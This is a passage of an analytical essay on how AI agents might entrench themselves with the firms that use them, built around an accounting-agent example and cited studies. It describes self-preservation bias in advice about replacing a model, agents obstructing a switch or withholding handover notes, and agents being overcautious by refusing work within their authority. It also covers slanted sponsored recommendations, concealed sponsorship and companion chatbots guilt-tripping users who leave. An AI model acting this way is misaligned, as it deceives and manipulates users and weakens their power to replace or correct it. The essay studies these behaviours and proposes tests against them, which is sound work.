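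An agent could also influence who judges its advice. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, rewrote the personal statements in 566 résumés to vary the candidate's attitude to AI, and had seven models choose between versions of the same résumé. Every model preferred a candidate who used AI without strong views to one who stressed verification and human oversight. The margin (wins minus losses) ranged from 16 to 81 percentage points. Differences in qualifications still mattered, so the preference would probably decide only close contests. But a firm that let its agent screen applicants for the bookkeeper's job might hire someone less inclined to question the agent.

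Mao and colleagues also had GPT-4o play company boards voting on proposals. Boards told to trust AI approved 86.5% of the flawed proposals, compared with 14.9% for sceptical boards. Much of this difference follows directly from the instructions. Boards whose instructions didn't mention AI approved proposals to hand decisions to AI and proposals for ordinary changes at almost the same rate.

### When the agent is right

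The agent may be right that it should do more of the work. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), which is mostly about the risks, accepts that AI advice can improve poor decisions and provide expertise to people who couldn't otherwise afford it. If the agent would collect 95% of overdue invoices and the bookkeeper collects 85%, a rule against the agent recommending itself would cost the wholesaler money every month.

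The cost of such a rule depends on how often the agent is right. Suppose, using invented figures, the firm has ten tasks it could hand over to AI. Handing over a task would save £3,000 if AI does it better and lose £2,000 if AI does it worse. The agent is as biased as possible, so it recommends AI for all ten. An outside accountant would charge £1,000 per task for a correct opinion.

| What the firm does | AI is better at 7 of 10 tasks | AI is better at 3 of 10 tasks |
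|---|---|---|
| Follows the biased agent | £15,000 | −£5,000 |
| Gets no advice and hands over nothing | £0 | £0 |
| Pays the accountant for all ten opinions | £11,000 | −£1,000 |

When AI is better at most of the tasks, the firm does best by following an adviser that says yes to everything. Banning the advice would cost it £15,000, and replacing the agent with the accountant would cost £4,000. When AI is better at only three of the tasks, following the biased advice is the worst choice. The controller asked for advice because she doesn't know which case applies to her firm. As models improve and AI becomes better at most of the tasks in more firms, a ban gets more expensive.

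The table leaves out the cost of depending on the agent. Each task the firm hands over makes it more expensive to stop using the agent later, because the firm loses skills and accumulates notes that nobody else can use. In the first column, the accountant becomes the better choice once that added cost exceeds about £1,330 per task, because her advice keeps the firm from handing over three tasks it should keep.

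The firm might also ignore some of the biased advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants rated AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but gave about the same amount to charity whether they had talked to an AI, a person or nobody. If business advice had as little effect, biased advice would do less damage. But donors may already know what they care about, while the controller is asking because she lacks information.

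Disclosure costs far less than hiring an accountant. The agent could tell the controller that its vendor would profit from the recommendation. This would do her no harm, but she would still not know whether the firm needed AI credit control. In simulations by Mao and colleagues, labelling a proposal as AI-generated made no difference to boards that trusted AI and lowered approval by nine percentage points on sceptical boards. This is weak evidence about controllers, because the boards were simulated and the label revealed who had written the proposal rather than who would profit. But it suggests that disclosure has the most effect on people who are already suspicious.

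A second opinion gives the controller more information, and laboratory experiments cited by Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that it can reduce overtreatment. The firm could save money by paying for one only where a handover would be hard to reverse. Alternatively, it could let the agent recommend itself but bar the vendor from supplying the new service. That would remove the vendor's motive, but not a preference the model had learned. It would also exclude the vendor even when it was the best supplier.

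The firm could let the agent recommend more work for itself only if it also proposes a trial against the present arrangement and states beforehand what result would show that the recommendation was wrong. This could keep most of the benefit of the agent's advice. An auditor could check that the agent set the threshold first and that the trial took place, without deciding whether the agent was biased. Someone else should choose the invoices for the trial, since the agent could favour itself by picking easy ones. If the agent is right, the firm loses a month of savings by running the trial. The bookkeeper keeps doing the work during the trial, so the agent has to compete with her while she is still good at it.

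## Discouraging alternatives

An agent can avoid competing with the bookkeeper, or anyone else, by persuading the controller not to try an alternative. When the subscription is up for renewal and she asks about the rival product, the agent could make false statements about it, slant the comparison, or leave out an option. If she decides to switch anyway, it could obstruct the move or make her feel guilty. These tactics are listed roughly from easiest to hardest for an outsider to see.

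### False statements and slanted comparisons

Suppose an agent tells a financial controller that a rival product can't import her ledger. An observer could find out whether this is false with a free trial. To judge whether the agent lied, the observer would also need to know what the agent had read, since a model's information about a product may be a year old. A rule can avoid this question by requiring the agent to check each claim about a competitor against a current source and name that source.

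A comparison can be slanted even if every statement in it is true. If an agent lists a rival's March outage among the risks of migrating, an observer needs to find out whether the agent's own vendor had outages too, and then decide whether the agent held both products to the same standard.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, found that models often slanted their advice without stating anything false. They set up 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking website, where simulated customers wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai. In the first experiment, the model had to recommend one of two similar flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5.

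The researchers had instructed the models to favour the sponsors. In one version of the system prompt, they asked the model to "prioritize displaying" the sponsors' flights, and in another they asked it to guide customers towards buying them. The experiment shows how readily models follow a seller's instructions at the customer's expense. It is not evidence that any model favours its own continued use, since no model's future depended on which ticket the customer bought.

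Still, a vendor could give the wholesaler's agent the same kind of instruction, and a counter-instruction might not help. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often.

In a second experiment, the customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the replies that mentioned a sponsored alternative on three separate measures. The ranges cover richer and poorer customers and, where the researchers tested both, answers with and without step-by-step reasoning.

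| Model | Described the sponsored flight more favourably | Concealed a price | Concealed the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 93–97% | 0% | 35–38% |
| GPT-5.1 | 18–51% | 0–9% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3–34% | 0% | 65–74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0–4% | 0% | 95–100% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 53–77% | 0–49% | 61–76% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42–78% | 83–99% | 84–91% |

Because the researchers chose the sponsors at random, an even-handed model would have described the sponsored flight more favourably at most half the time. Claude almost never did so, but it also almost never disclosed the sponsorship. Grok disclosed the sponsorship more often than not and praised the sponsored flight nearly every time. A single bias score would not have shown that Grok, which favoured the sponsored flights more, also disclosed the sponsorship more often.

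In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on two of the same models and ten others, some of them newer. Qwen3.5-9B, released in February 2026, recommended the sponsored flight 81% of the time, while the small Phi-4-mini did so 17% of the time. They first measured concealment of sponsorship at 3%, although they expected about 96% based on the original results. The judge had read the models' private reasoning and counted the word "sponsoring" there as telling the customer. An auditor who checks for disclosure in an agent's full log could make the same mistake.

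### Advice on one's own replacement

Models can also slant a comparison without being told to favour a seller. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether to replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better on standard tests. Each model considered 1,000 cases twice, once as the system already in use and once as the proposed replacement. The test scores were the same both times, so a consistent adviser would give the same answer.

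Migliarini and colleagues counted how often a model favored itself in both roles, recommending keeping the old system when it played the old system and switching when it played the new one. This happened in more than 40% of cases for 13 of the 23 models. The rate was 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast without reasoning, 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that answered at random would favor itself in both roles 25% of the time, but it would recommend against itself in both roles just as often, which the researchers report was extremely rare.

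When playing the old system, the biased models often cited switching costs and operational risks that the question hadn't mentioned, but when playing the replacement, they dismissed the same costs as negligible. The bias was strongest when the new system was less than two percentage points better. Reasoning reduced it, with one Qwen model scoring 76.6% in its ordinary version and 33.2% in its reasoning version. Describing the successor as a continuation of the model also reduced the bias, while describing it as a competitor increased it. If that holds for agents at work, the wholesaler's agent would be more even-handed about its maker's next model than about the rival product.

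This is much closer to the controller's renewal question than the flight experiment is, but the prompt still assigned the roles. A model told that it is the proposed replacement may assume that its job is to argue for itself. The advice depended on which side the model was on, but that doesn't show that keeping the old system was the wrong choice, because switching costs are real. The controller could check for the same dependence by giving a fresh copy of the agent the same facts with the positions swapped, so that the rival is the product already installed.

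### Leaving out an option

When the agent recommended AI for credit control, it didn't mention that the firm's accounting package can send payment reminders. Every shortlist leaves something out, so to call this omission wrong, an observer needs to know that the option existed, that the agent knew about it or would have found it with a reasonable search, and that it was good enough to include. A log showing that the agent had opened the page about reminders would help, but if the agent never looked, the log would not show the omission.

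An auditor could test whether an agent discourages alternatives by putting a suitable, cheaper service in the files it will search. The agent should either recommend that service or give a reason for rejecting it. A rule could also require the agent to list every option it considered, including the tools the firm already owns, and briefly explain why it rejected each one.

The controller is unlikely to notice an omission or a slant herself. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 participants chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with the search engine, which is close to chance, and 61.2% of the time when a chatbot tried to persuade them. Most didn't notice the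 steering, and labelling the sponsored books did not significantly reduce its effect. The controller would probably take more care over an accounting system than the participants took over a free book, but she would also find the advice harder to check.

### Obstructing a switch

Once the controller has decided to stop using the agent, she might tell it to export its notes and hand over the logins. If the export takes six weeks, an observer needs to know how long a cooperative agent would have taken and whether there was a good reason for the delay. Software migrations often run late for innocent reasons, so a deliberate delay is hard to recognise.

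Repeated objections are easier to check, because an auditor could count them and compare their contents. The agent should warn the controller if leaving in the middle of a close would lose half-matched invoices, because she may not know that. A third warning with no new facts only slows her down. The firm could therefore allow the agent to object once to a decision to leave, and again only if something has changed.

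Wu and colleagues measured a mild form of obstruction in their second experiment. After the customer had named a flight, Grok 4.1 Fast brought up a more expensive sponsored alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 did so between 81% and 94% of the time. The interruption required only one more message from the customer, and the experiment didn't test whether a model would delay or refuse the booking.

Even without AI, companies have for years made it hard for customers to leave. Some websites let users delete an account only from a desktop browser, or make them confirm the request by email. The Federal Trade Commission obtained an order requiring Match Group, which owns dating apps, to make subscriptions easier to cancel.

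### When users say goodbye to a companion

The best evidence on appeals to guilt and attachment comes from companion apps, whose chatbots act as friends or romantic partners. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps reply when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving.

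In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Flourish, a wellness app, produced no manipulative replies, so companion chatbots don't have to behave this way. The most common tactics were to suggest that the user was leaving too soon and to imply that leaving would hurt the companion. Two of the researchers classified the replies and almost always agreed, which suggests that crude appeals are easy to identify from a transcript.

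To test whether these replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each participant received one of six replies at random and could then stay or leave.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
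| Complaining that the user hadn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Wanting to say "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the last reply, and anger helped explain why people sent more messages after all five manipulative replies. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of it. Guilt may have had no effect because 15 minutes is too short for anyone to feel responsible for a chatbot. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, about three-quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving. In a separate experiment, manipulative replies made people more inclined to stop using the app, so a developer that trained a companion to prolong conversations could lose customers.

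Longer relationships may work differently. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults. Six of the relationships had ended. One woman had decided to delete Replika after her exams, but the companion's farewell made her doubt the decision. When another tried to leave a Character.AI character, it replied that it would kill itself if she did. A third had a boyfriend, and her companion sent notifications asking why she was with him and claiming that it "could be better".

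Chen and Hiniker call such designs "Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns" because they exploit people's impulse to look after a relationship to benefit the product. Their study can't show how common these patterns are, because they recruited a small group through online forums and by contacting people who had posted about their companions. Some of the behaviour may also have come from the characters. A user had created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character from a book. The companions didn't always discourage alternatives. When the woman who used Replika said she wanted to go out and meet people, it told her this might be good for her, though it added that she would always have it.

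To call an appeal of this kind wrong, an observer would have to know something about the user's state of mind and whether the message gave her any real reason to stay. The words alone are not enough, because "I'll miss our conversations" could be a courtesy to one user and pressure on another who is lonely.

### From companions to office work

Most of this pressure depends on a relationship that the wholesaler's controller doesn't have with her accounting software. She is spending the firm's money, she has colleagues to consult, and another 98 seconds of conversation wouldn't get a contract renewed, so the agent would gain little by telling her that it exists solely for her.

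The agent could also use the curiosity tactic. When the controller gives notice, it might reply that it has just found something odd in three supplier payments. Unlike a companion's "one more thing", this could be true and important, so agents should not be barred from raising new matters at the end. The agent should report the problem immediately and in full, without making the details depend on her staying. An auditor could check from the message alone whether it did this.

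Attachment could also discourage switching in an office, though less obviously. An agent that tells a company's controller, "I've spent a year learning how your suppliers work," describes a real drawback of switching, but it may also make her feel that leaving would be ungrateful. The agent could instead tell her how many hours a replacement would need to learn the same things.

The same models can also serve as both companions and work agents. Six of Chen and Hiniker's participants had formed their relationships with general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. When one man told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, its reply raised the possibility that he would stop talking to it when his life improved. That model could be running the monthly accounting close elsewhere, although its instructions and setting would be very different.

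De Freitas and colleagues' method applies to office agents better than their results do. A tester could send an agent 200 cancellation notices, vary the reasons given, and classify the replies. This would be inexpensive and would test behaviour at an easily identified moment.

### Airlines that listed their own flights first

Regulators have already dealt with one industry in which the company comparing the products also sold one of them. American travel agents booked flights through computer reservation systems owned by airlines. Before 1984, the screens listed the owners' flights first, according to The IT Law Wiki's summary of a US government report. The order mattered because a screen showed only about seven lines, and agents were most likely to book the first flight. According to the Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)*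 (1997), this was partly because the first flight was often the best, but a higher position alone also brought a flight more bookings.

In 1984, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, barred computer reservation systems from using an airline's identity to select or rank flights. A federal appeals court upheld the rules in 1985 (Federal Register, 2004). The systems could still rank flights by any feature of the service, such as departure time, if they treated all airlines alike. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) also required them to give their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

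The Board could define the forbidden act exactly because each flight was a record with fixed fields, one of which was the airline, and a formula set the order. Let s(x, c) be the score that decides a flight's position, where x stands for its times, stops and other features and c is the airline. The rule required that

s(x, c) = s(x, c′)

for any two airlines c and c′. In other words, changing the airline's name on a flight must not move it up or down the list. An inspector could test this without knowing which flight was best for the passenger or what the owners had intended.

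The owners found ways around the rule. It applied only to each system's main display, so some systems offered biased secondary displays until the Department stopped them. Owners could also choose a formula that ignored airlines' names but favoured their own flights. The Apollo system, whose main American owners were United and US Airways, gave heavy weight to how close a flight's departure was to the time the traveller requested. For a traveller who asked for nine o'clock, a seven-hour journey with a change of planes leaving at 9:05 could rank above a five-hour flight without a change leaving at 9:40. Airlines such as Alaska and Midwest Express, which didn't run their flights through large hubs, complained that this favoured United and US Airways, which did.

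Apollo also ranked connections on a single airline higher. This was reasonable, since most travellers prefer them, but Apollo counted a small airline that flew under United's code as part of United. Itineraries that reached Denver on that airline and continued on United appeared above those that reached Denver on Frontier, even though Frontier flew jets and the small airline flew turboprops.

The Department responded in 1997 with two specific rules. Each system had to offer at least one display without the preference for single-airline connections, and every display had either to give real weight to total journey time or to favour flights without a change of planes. The Department postponed a broader rule that would have required ranking criteria to be rationally related to consumers' preferences. It had rejected a similar proposal in 1992, partly because officials would have had to second-guess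 the systems' choices and they doubted there was a single best way to rank flights.

In 2004, the Department decided to abolish all the rules on reservation systems, including the ban on biased displays, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin. Current regulations in the eCFR, the online federal code, instead require a system that favours certain airlines to disclose this at the top of each page of results. The experiments by Salvi and colleagues give some reason to doubt that disclosure protects buyers when an AI is doing the persuading.

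### A display rule for agents that compare tools

An equivalent rule would forbid an agent from ranking tools by who makes them or whether the firm already uses them. Swapping the tools' names, as with the labels in the credit-control test, would show whether the agent favoured itself or its maker.

The rule would be harder to apply to software than to flights. Who makes a tool can matter, for example because of the maker's security record, so the agent would have to list that record as a criterion and apply it to every maker. There is also no complete database of accounting tools, so the agent could leave out a rival before the ranking begins. The rule would also have to cover anything the agent writes outside the comparison, because that text could work like a biased secondary display.

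Asking for a standard format may greatly reduce biased recommendations. Maier and colleagues had the simulated customers ask for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation. Recommendations of sponsored flights fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across the ten open models, and from 53.0% to zero across the two OpenAI models. The flights differed mainly in price, so a table made the better choice obvious. A table would probably help less in comparing two accounting products, which would differ in many ways.

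The agent could also choose criteria that suit it, as Apollo did. Suppose the wholesaler's agent costs £2,000 a year, and the rival costs £1,500 a year plus £1,200 to move to. Over one year, staying costs £2,000 and switching costs £2,700. Over three years, staying costs £6,000 and switching £5,700. An agent that ranks products by first-year cost puts itself first without considering product names, and first-year cost is an ordinary thing to compare. Swapping the names wouldn't reveal the problem as long as the moving cost stayed with the product that wasn't installed. The controller would have to choose the period herself before the agent showed her either total.

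## Definitions tested on the same cases

An agent that ranks products by first-year cost could be trying to mislead or following ordinary accounting practice. People who define entrenchment differently will disagree about which agents engage in it. One way to compare their definitions is to apply each to the same cases.

### What a definition needs

A workable definition produces the same verdict no matter who applies it, including the agent while it works and an auditor a year later. It depends only on facts the auditor can obtain. It doesn't count ordinary good work as steering, and an agent or vendor can't appear to comply with it without changing its behavior.

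Getting judges to agree is difficult. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* tests agents against legal duties in 47 scenarios, partly by having a language model judge the replies. The project has not yet measured how much the model's verdicts vary between runs. The project also found that the agent sometimes refused requests that were within its authority, citing concerns that weren't in the scenario. An agent can fail its principal by being too careful, so a definition that leads agents to avoid legitimate work does harm.

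These requirements conflict somewhat. Auditors agree most easily about counts and dates, which are also the easiest for an agent to manipulate.

### Six agents

Suppose six wholesalers each use a different agent. Three of the firms receive the same invoice-matching program, without handover notes:

- One agent withholds the notes so that the firm will go on needing it.
- One omits them out of habit, because its training never rewarded writing them.
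- One omits them to save the firm the four hours that writing them would take.

The other three agents do different work:

- One builds a monthly close that depends on its own judgement. The controller has read an estimate of what leaving would cost and chosen this design because it catches more odd invoices.
- One recommends AI for credit control, and it is right. In a fair trial, the AI collected 95% of overdue invoices and the bookkeeper collected 85%.
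- One recommends its maker's £3,000 premium plan, although the £2,000 standard plan does everything the firm needs. Its maker rewarded it in training for selling upgrades.

A replacement would need 15 hours to take over the matching program with notes and 40 hours without them. If each firm has a 30% chance of replacing its agent, the notes save 7.5 hours on average and take four hours to write. The agent that leaves them out to save money therefore raises the firm's expected costs.

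Most people would condemn the agent that withholds its notes and the one that upsells. They would clear the agent whose owner accepted the dependence and the one that was right about credit control. The cases of habit and false economy are harder to judge. Neither agent schemed, but a successor needs the same 40 hours at their firms as at the firm whose agent withheld its notes. A rule meant to protect firms should therefore cover all three omissions, though one meant to assign blame might not.

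The table shows whether each of five definitions counts the agent's conduct as a breach.

| Agent's conduct | Motive | Any rise in the gap | Benefit and detriment | Better option passed over | Identity swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds notes to stay needed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Omits notes from habit | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Omits notes to save cost | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
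| Builds dependence the owner accepted | No | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
| Rightly recommends AI | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Upsells as its maker trained it to | Unclear | No | Yes | No | Yes |

### Acting in order to stay in use

A definition by motive covers an agent that acts in order to stay in use. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner try to make "in order to" precise in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). They start from the idea that someone intends an outcome if they would not have acted had the act made no difference to that outcome.

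In one example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 units to Louis and Sibella's is worth nothing. Louis would not plant the bomb if it made no difference to whether Rufus died, so he intends to kill Rufus. He would still plant it if it made no difference to whether Sibella died, so he doesn't intend to kill her.

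Now suppose each death is worth 50 units to him. Either would be reason enough to plant the bomb, so checking them one at a time suggests that he intends neither. The full definition therefore looks for the smallest set of outcomes that would leave him no reason to prefer the bomb if they were going to happen anyway, and that set includes both deaths. Without this step, an agent that omits notes partly to save effort and partly to stay needed could be judged to intend neither, because either reason alone was enough.

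The verdict also depends on which alternative one compares the act with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who chooses between two jobs that each pay $1,000. The one he takes will impress his girlfriend, and the other would please his parents. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is having no job, but only to impress her if the alternative is the other job. Similarly, an auditor who compares the matching program with no program may conclude that the agent intended to get the close done. An auditor who compares it with the same program plus notes may conclude that the agent intended to stay in use.

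*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns a similar idea into a test of behaviour. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would leave the garage alone if he were guaranteed the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still burn it down if he knew the car was guaranteed to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car. An observer who can arrange these guarantees can test Bob's intentions without knowing beforehand what he wants.

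The definition also covers agents that try to stay in use only as a means to another goal. A robot that resists being switched off so that it can finish fetching coffee intends to stay on, even if it cares only about the coffee. Likewise, an agent that withholds notes because it believes nobody else would do the close properly intends to stay in use.

To apply the test at the wholesaler, a tester could tell fresh copies of the agent that the firm has signed a five-year contract that cannot be cancelled. An agent that omits notes from habit would still omit them, and one that omits them to keep costs down would have even less reason to write them, because any successor is now further off. If the copies did write notes, the most likely explanation would therefore be that the agent had omitted them before to stay in use. A lack of notes would prove little, because an agent with nothing left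 to gain by withholding them might still not bother to write them.

Ward and colleagues tried their test on GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By the test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help, and that verdict seems right.

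In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised that the instructions were for an explosive until the user mentioned it, or that the user's comment made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Telling an agent about a five-year contract could similarly change more than the tester intended.

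### Incentives created in training

A developer can check whether an agent's training gave it a reason to upsell, without testing the agent's motives. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses diagrams in which arrows link a system's decision, its effects and its reward. In one example, a system recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts can change the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. The system may therefore have an "instrumental control incentive", meaning that it can get more reward by changing the user's opinions. Everitt and colleagues would remove this incentive by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences.

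For the agent trained to upsell, the arrows run from its recommendation to the controller's purchase, and from the purchase to the reward. The developer could instead reward the agent for recommending the same plan as a reviewer who relied on a list of the firm's needs, written before the agent spoke to the controller. Persuading the controller to buy more would then not increase the agent's reward.

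Such a diagram can rule out an incentive, but a path through it shows only that one is possible. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show how strong the incentive is. An agent also might not learn to want what its training rewarded. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent trained on a video game in which a coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and ran to the end. The upselling agent may likewise have learned to praise its maker's premium plan without aiming at a sale, so the table lists its motive as unclear.

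Some researchers would object to looking for motives at all. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that studies of AI scheming often describe models as having beliefs and goals when the findings don't support this. One such study found that models could recognise transcripts of evaluations and called this ability "evaluation awareness". Ward and colleagues' test avoids part of this objection because it defines intention by how behaviour changes and makes no claim about what goes on inside the model.

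The test still has to allow for cases it can't decide. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a method that does this when examining an agent's conduct after the fact. The method scores how strongly the conduct points to intention and how much agency the agent had. If the agency score is too low or the intention score falls between two thresholds, the method generates altered versions of the events and averages the scores over all of them. If the averages are still inconclusive, the verdict is that there isn't enough evidence either way.

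Developers can run thousands of altered versions, but the wholesaler's auditor usually has one finished program and one log, so a rule that depends on motive would seldom lead to a verdict.

### Any rise in the replacement-cost gap

The auditor could ignore why the agent left out the notes and just measure the replacement-cost gap. The missing notes widen the gap by 25 hours at each of the three firms, and a handover test can estimate that increase.

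Good work also widens the gap. If an agent finds a way to run the close in six hours a year instead of ten, it saves the firm 12 hours over three years and widens the gap by the same amount, because keeping the incumbent now takes less time. An agent forbidden to widen the gap would have to forgo this improvement. The agent that was right about credit control also breaks the rule, because the bookkeeper will lose practice once she stops doing the work.

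The upselling agent passes because the premium plan costs the firm £1,000 a year more without making it harder to leave. A replacement looks cheaper by comparison, so the gap shrinks. An agent could even offset the missing notes' effect on the gap by charging more.

Counting only increases in what the replacement would have to spend would no longer condemn the faster close, but it would still condemn the good advice on credit control and the dependence that the controller chose. The gap is more useful for deciding when to look into the design than for judging whether the agent did wrong. A firm could allow increases up to some limit and investigate the reasons only for larger ones.

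### Benefit to the agent, detriment to the user

The U.S. Senate discussion draft on AI agents forbids conduct that benefits the agent to the user's detriment. If "benefit" includes a better chance of continued use and any gain to the provider, this definition comes closest to the judgments most people would make. It covers the missing notes, whatever the reason for them, because each of the three firms loses 3.5 hours on average. It allows the advice on credit control because the firm also gains.

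It also covers the upselling, which resembles a case in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025). A user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. The purchase meets the user's request, so she may never find out about the cheaper offer.

The detriment there is exactly $25, because the item is the same. Detriment is harder to measure in an example from Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), in which a user asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than she expected. The law firm uses the example to ask who should bear the loss. To measure the loss, an auditor would first have to decide which hotel the agent should have booked, and two auditors could easily choose different ones.

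The dependence the controller accepted raises the same problem. More of her odd invoices get caught, but she will pay more if she ever leaves. Whether she is worse off overall depends on how much each is worth. Her consent doesn't settle the matter, because users can't waive the draft's duties.

Vendors could not easily avoid the draft's duties through their contracts. The draft excludes terms of service that conflict with those duties from any assessment of what a user could reasonably expect, so a vendor gains nothing by writing that customers should expect no documentation. The record-keeping requirement is weaker because it doesn't cover records that the user has told the agent to delete. An agent could suggest clearing old logs to save space, and a user who agreed would be destroying the evidence.

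One defence of the wording is that courts often apply broad standards, and a few decided cases could make the common situations predictable. Until then, vendors would face a lot of uncertainty. Under the draft, the Federal Trade Commission would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. If a similar law covered business software, a vendor that left the same notes out for 300 customers could face 300 violations before any court had decided whether missing notes were a detriment.

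### A better option passed over

A court needs something to compare the agent's choice with, and a definition can specify it. Under a definition by comparison, an agent commits a breach if it passed over an available option that was at least as good for the principal and easier to hand over. If the agent chose c and could have chosen d, this means

V(d) ≥ V(c) and H(d) < H(c)

H is the cost of the best replacement taking over. V is the expected value to the principal after subtracting all costs, including H times the chance of replacement.

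The matching program does the same work with or without notes, so only the firm's time matters. With notes, the firm spends four hours writing them and has a 30% chance of a 15-hour takeover, for an expected total of 8.5 hours. Without notes, it has a 30% chance of a 40-hour takeover, for an expected total of 12 hours. The version with notes is better for the firm and easier to hand over, so all three agents that left them out are in breach.

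If the chance of replacement were 10%, the totals would be 5.5 hours with notes and 4 hours without. None of the three agents would then meet the definition, not even the one that withheld the notes in order to stay. The notes are worth writing only when the chance of replacement is above 16%.

Clearing an agent that acted in bad faith looks like a serious fault in a definition. The best defence is that the firm lost nothing on average, and that the developer can still investigate the motive. The definition also doesn't clear an agent that had already written notes for its own use. Handing them over would have taken almost no effort, so withholding them is a breach at any realistic chance of replacement. An auditor may be able to tell from the logs whether such notes existed.

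An agent shouldn't fall outside a definition just because it never thought about its successor. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar excuse in the case of a doctor who honestly believes a drug is safe because he hasn't read the warnings. They would judge him by the probabilities he would have assigned if he had read them. An agent could likewise be judged by the probabilities it would have assigned if it had considered how often firms of this kind change their software.

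The definition doesn't cover the upselling, because the standard plan is no easier to leave than the premium one. Without the condition about handover, it would cover both the upselling and the $450 purchase. But then any inferior choice would count as entrenchment, even one that did nothing to keep the agent in use.

### Who sets the weights

Options are much harder to compare when neither is better on every count. The design the controller accepted catches more odd invoices, but a plainer one would be easier to switch away from. Someone has to decide how many more missed invoices to accept for each hour saved in a takeover.

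Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blame shows how much can depend on such a weight. In simplified form, it is

blame = δ·(N − k)/N

where δ is how much likelier the act made a bad outcome than the alternative would have, and k is how much more the alternative would have cost. N is a number larger than the cost of any available act, and a larger N means that cost is less of an excuse.

Suppose the missing notes raise the chance of a late close after a handover from 5% to 20%, and writing them takes four hours. Then δ is 0.15 and k is 4. The blame is 0.03 if N is 5 and 0.135 if N is 40, more than four times as much for the same omission. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of N is somewhat subjective.

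The principal should set the weights before the work begins. If the agent chose them, it could favour the design it preferred, and if an auditor chose them afterwards, the agent would have had no rule to follow while it worked. The controller could take a few minutes to write down the chance of replacement, the cost of an hour and the cost of a missed invoice, though she would be guessing at some of them.

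Many controllers won't do even that. The rule could then be narrowed so that an agent breaches it only if the option it chose was worse in some respect and better in none. Almost every design would pass, since nearly all are better at something. The rule would still cover an agent that withheld existing notes, which may be the clearest case of entrenchment that an outsider can prove.

### Changing who benefits

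In an identity swap, the tester changes only who would benefit from the agent's choice and checks whether the choice changes. The test doesn't require access to the model's weights.

Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* describes Bob, whose shopping agent might recommend a dishwasher because its manufacturer pays the agent's provider the highest commission. A tester could switch that commission to another manufacturer while keeping the dishwashers the same. If the agent then recommended the other manufacturer's dishwasher, the tester would know that the commission influenced the advice, without having to decide which dishwasher suited Bob.

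Everitt and colleagues discuss a formal relative of this test that researchers use to study discrimination. A decision is "counterfactually fair" with respect to an attribute such as race if

P(the decision would be d if A were a′ | x, a) = P(the decision is d | x, a)

for every decision d. Here a is a person's actual value of the attribute A, a′ is any other value, and x is what the system observes about the person.

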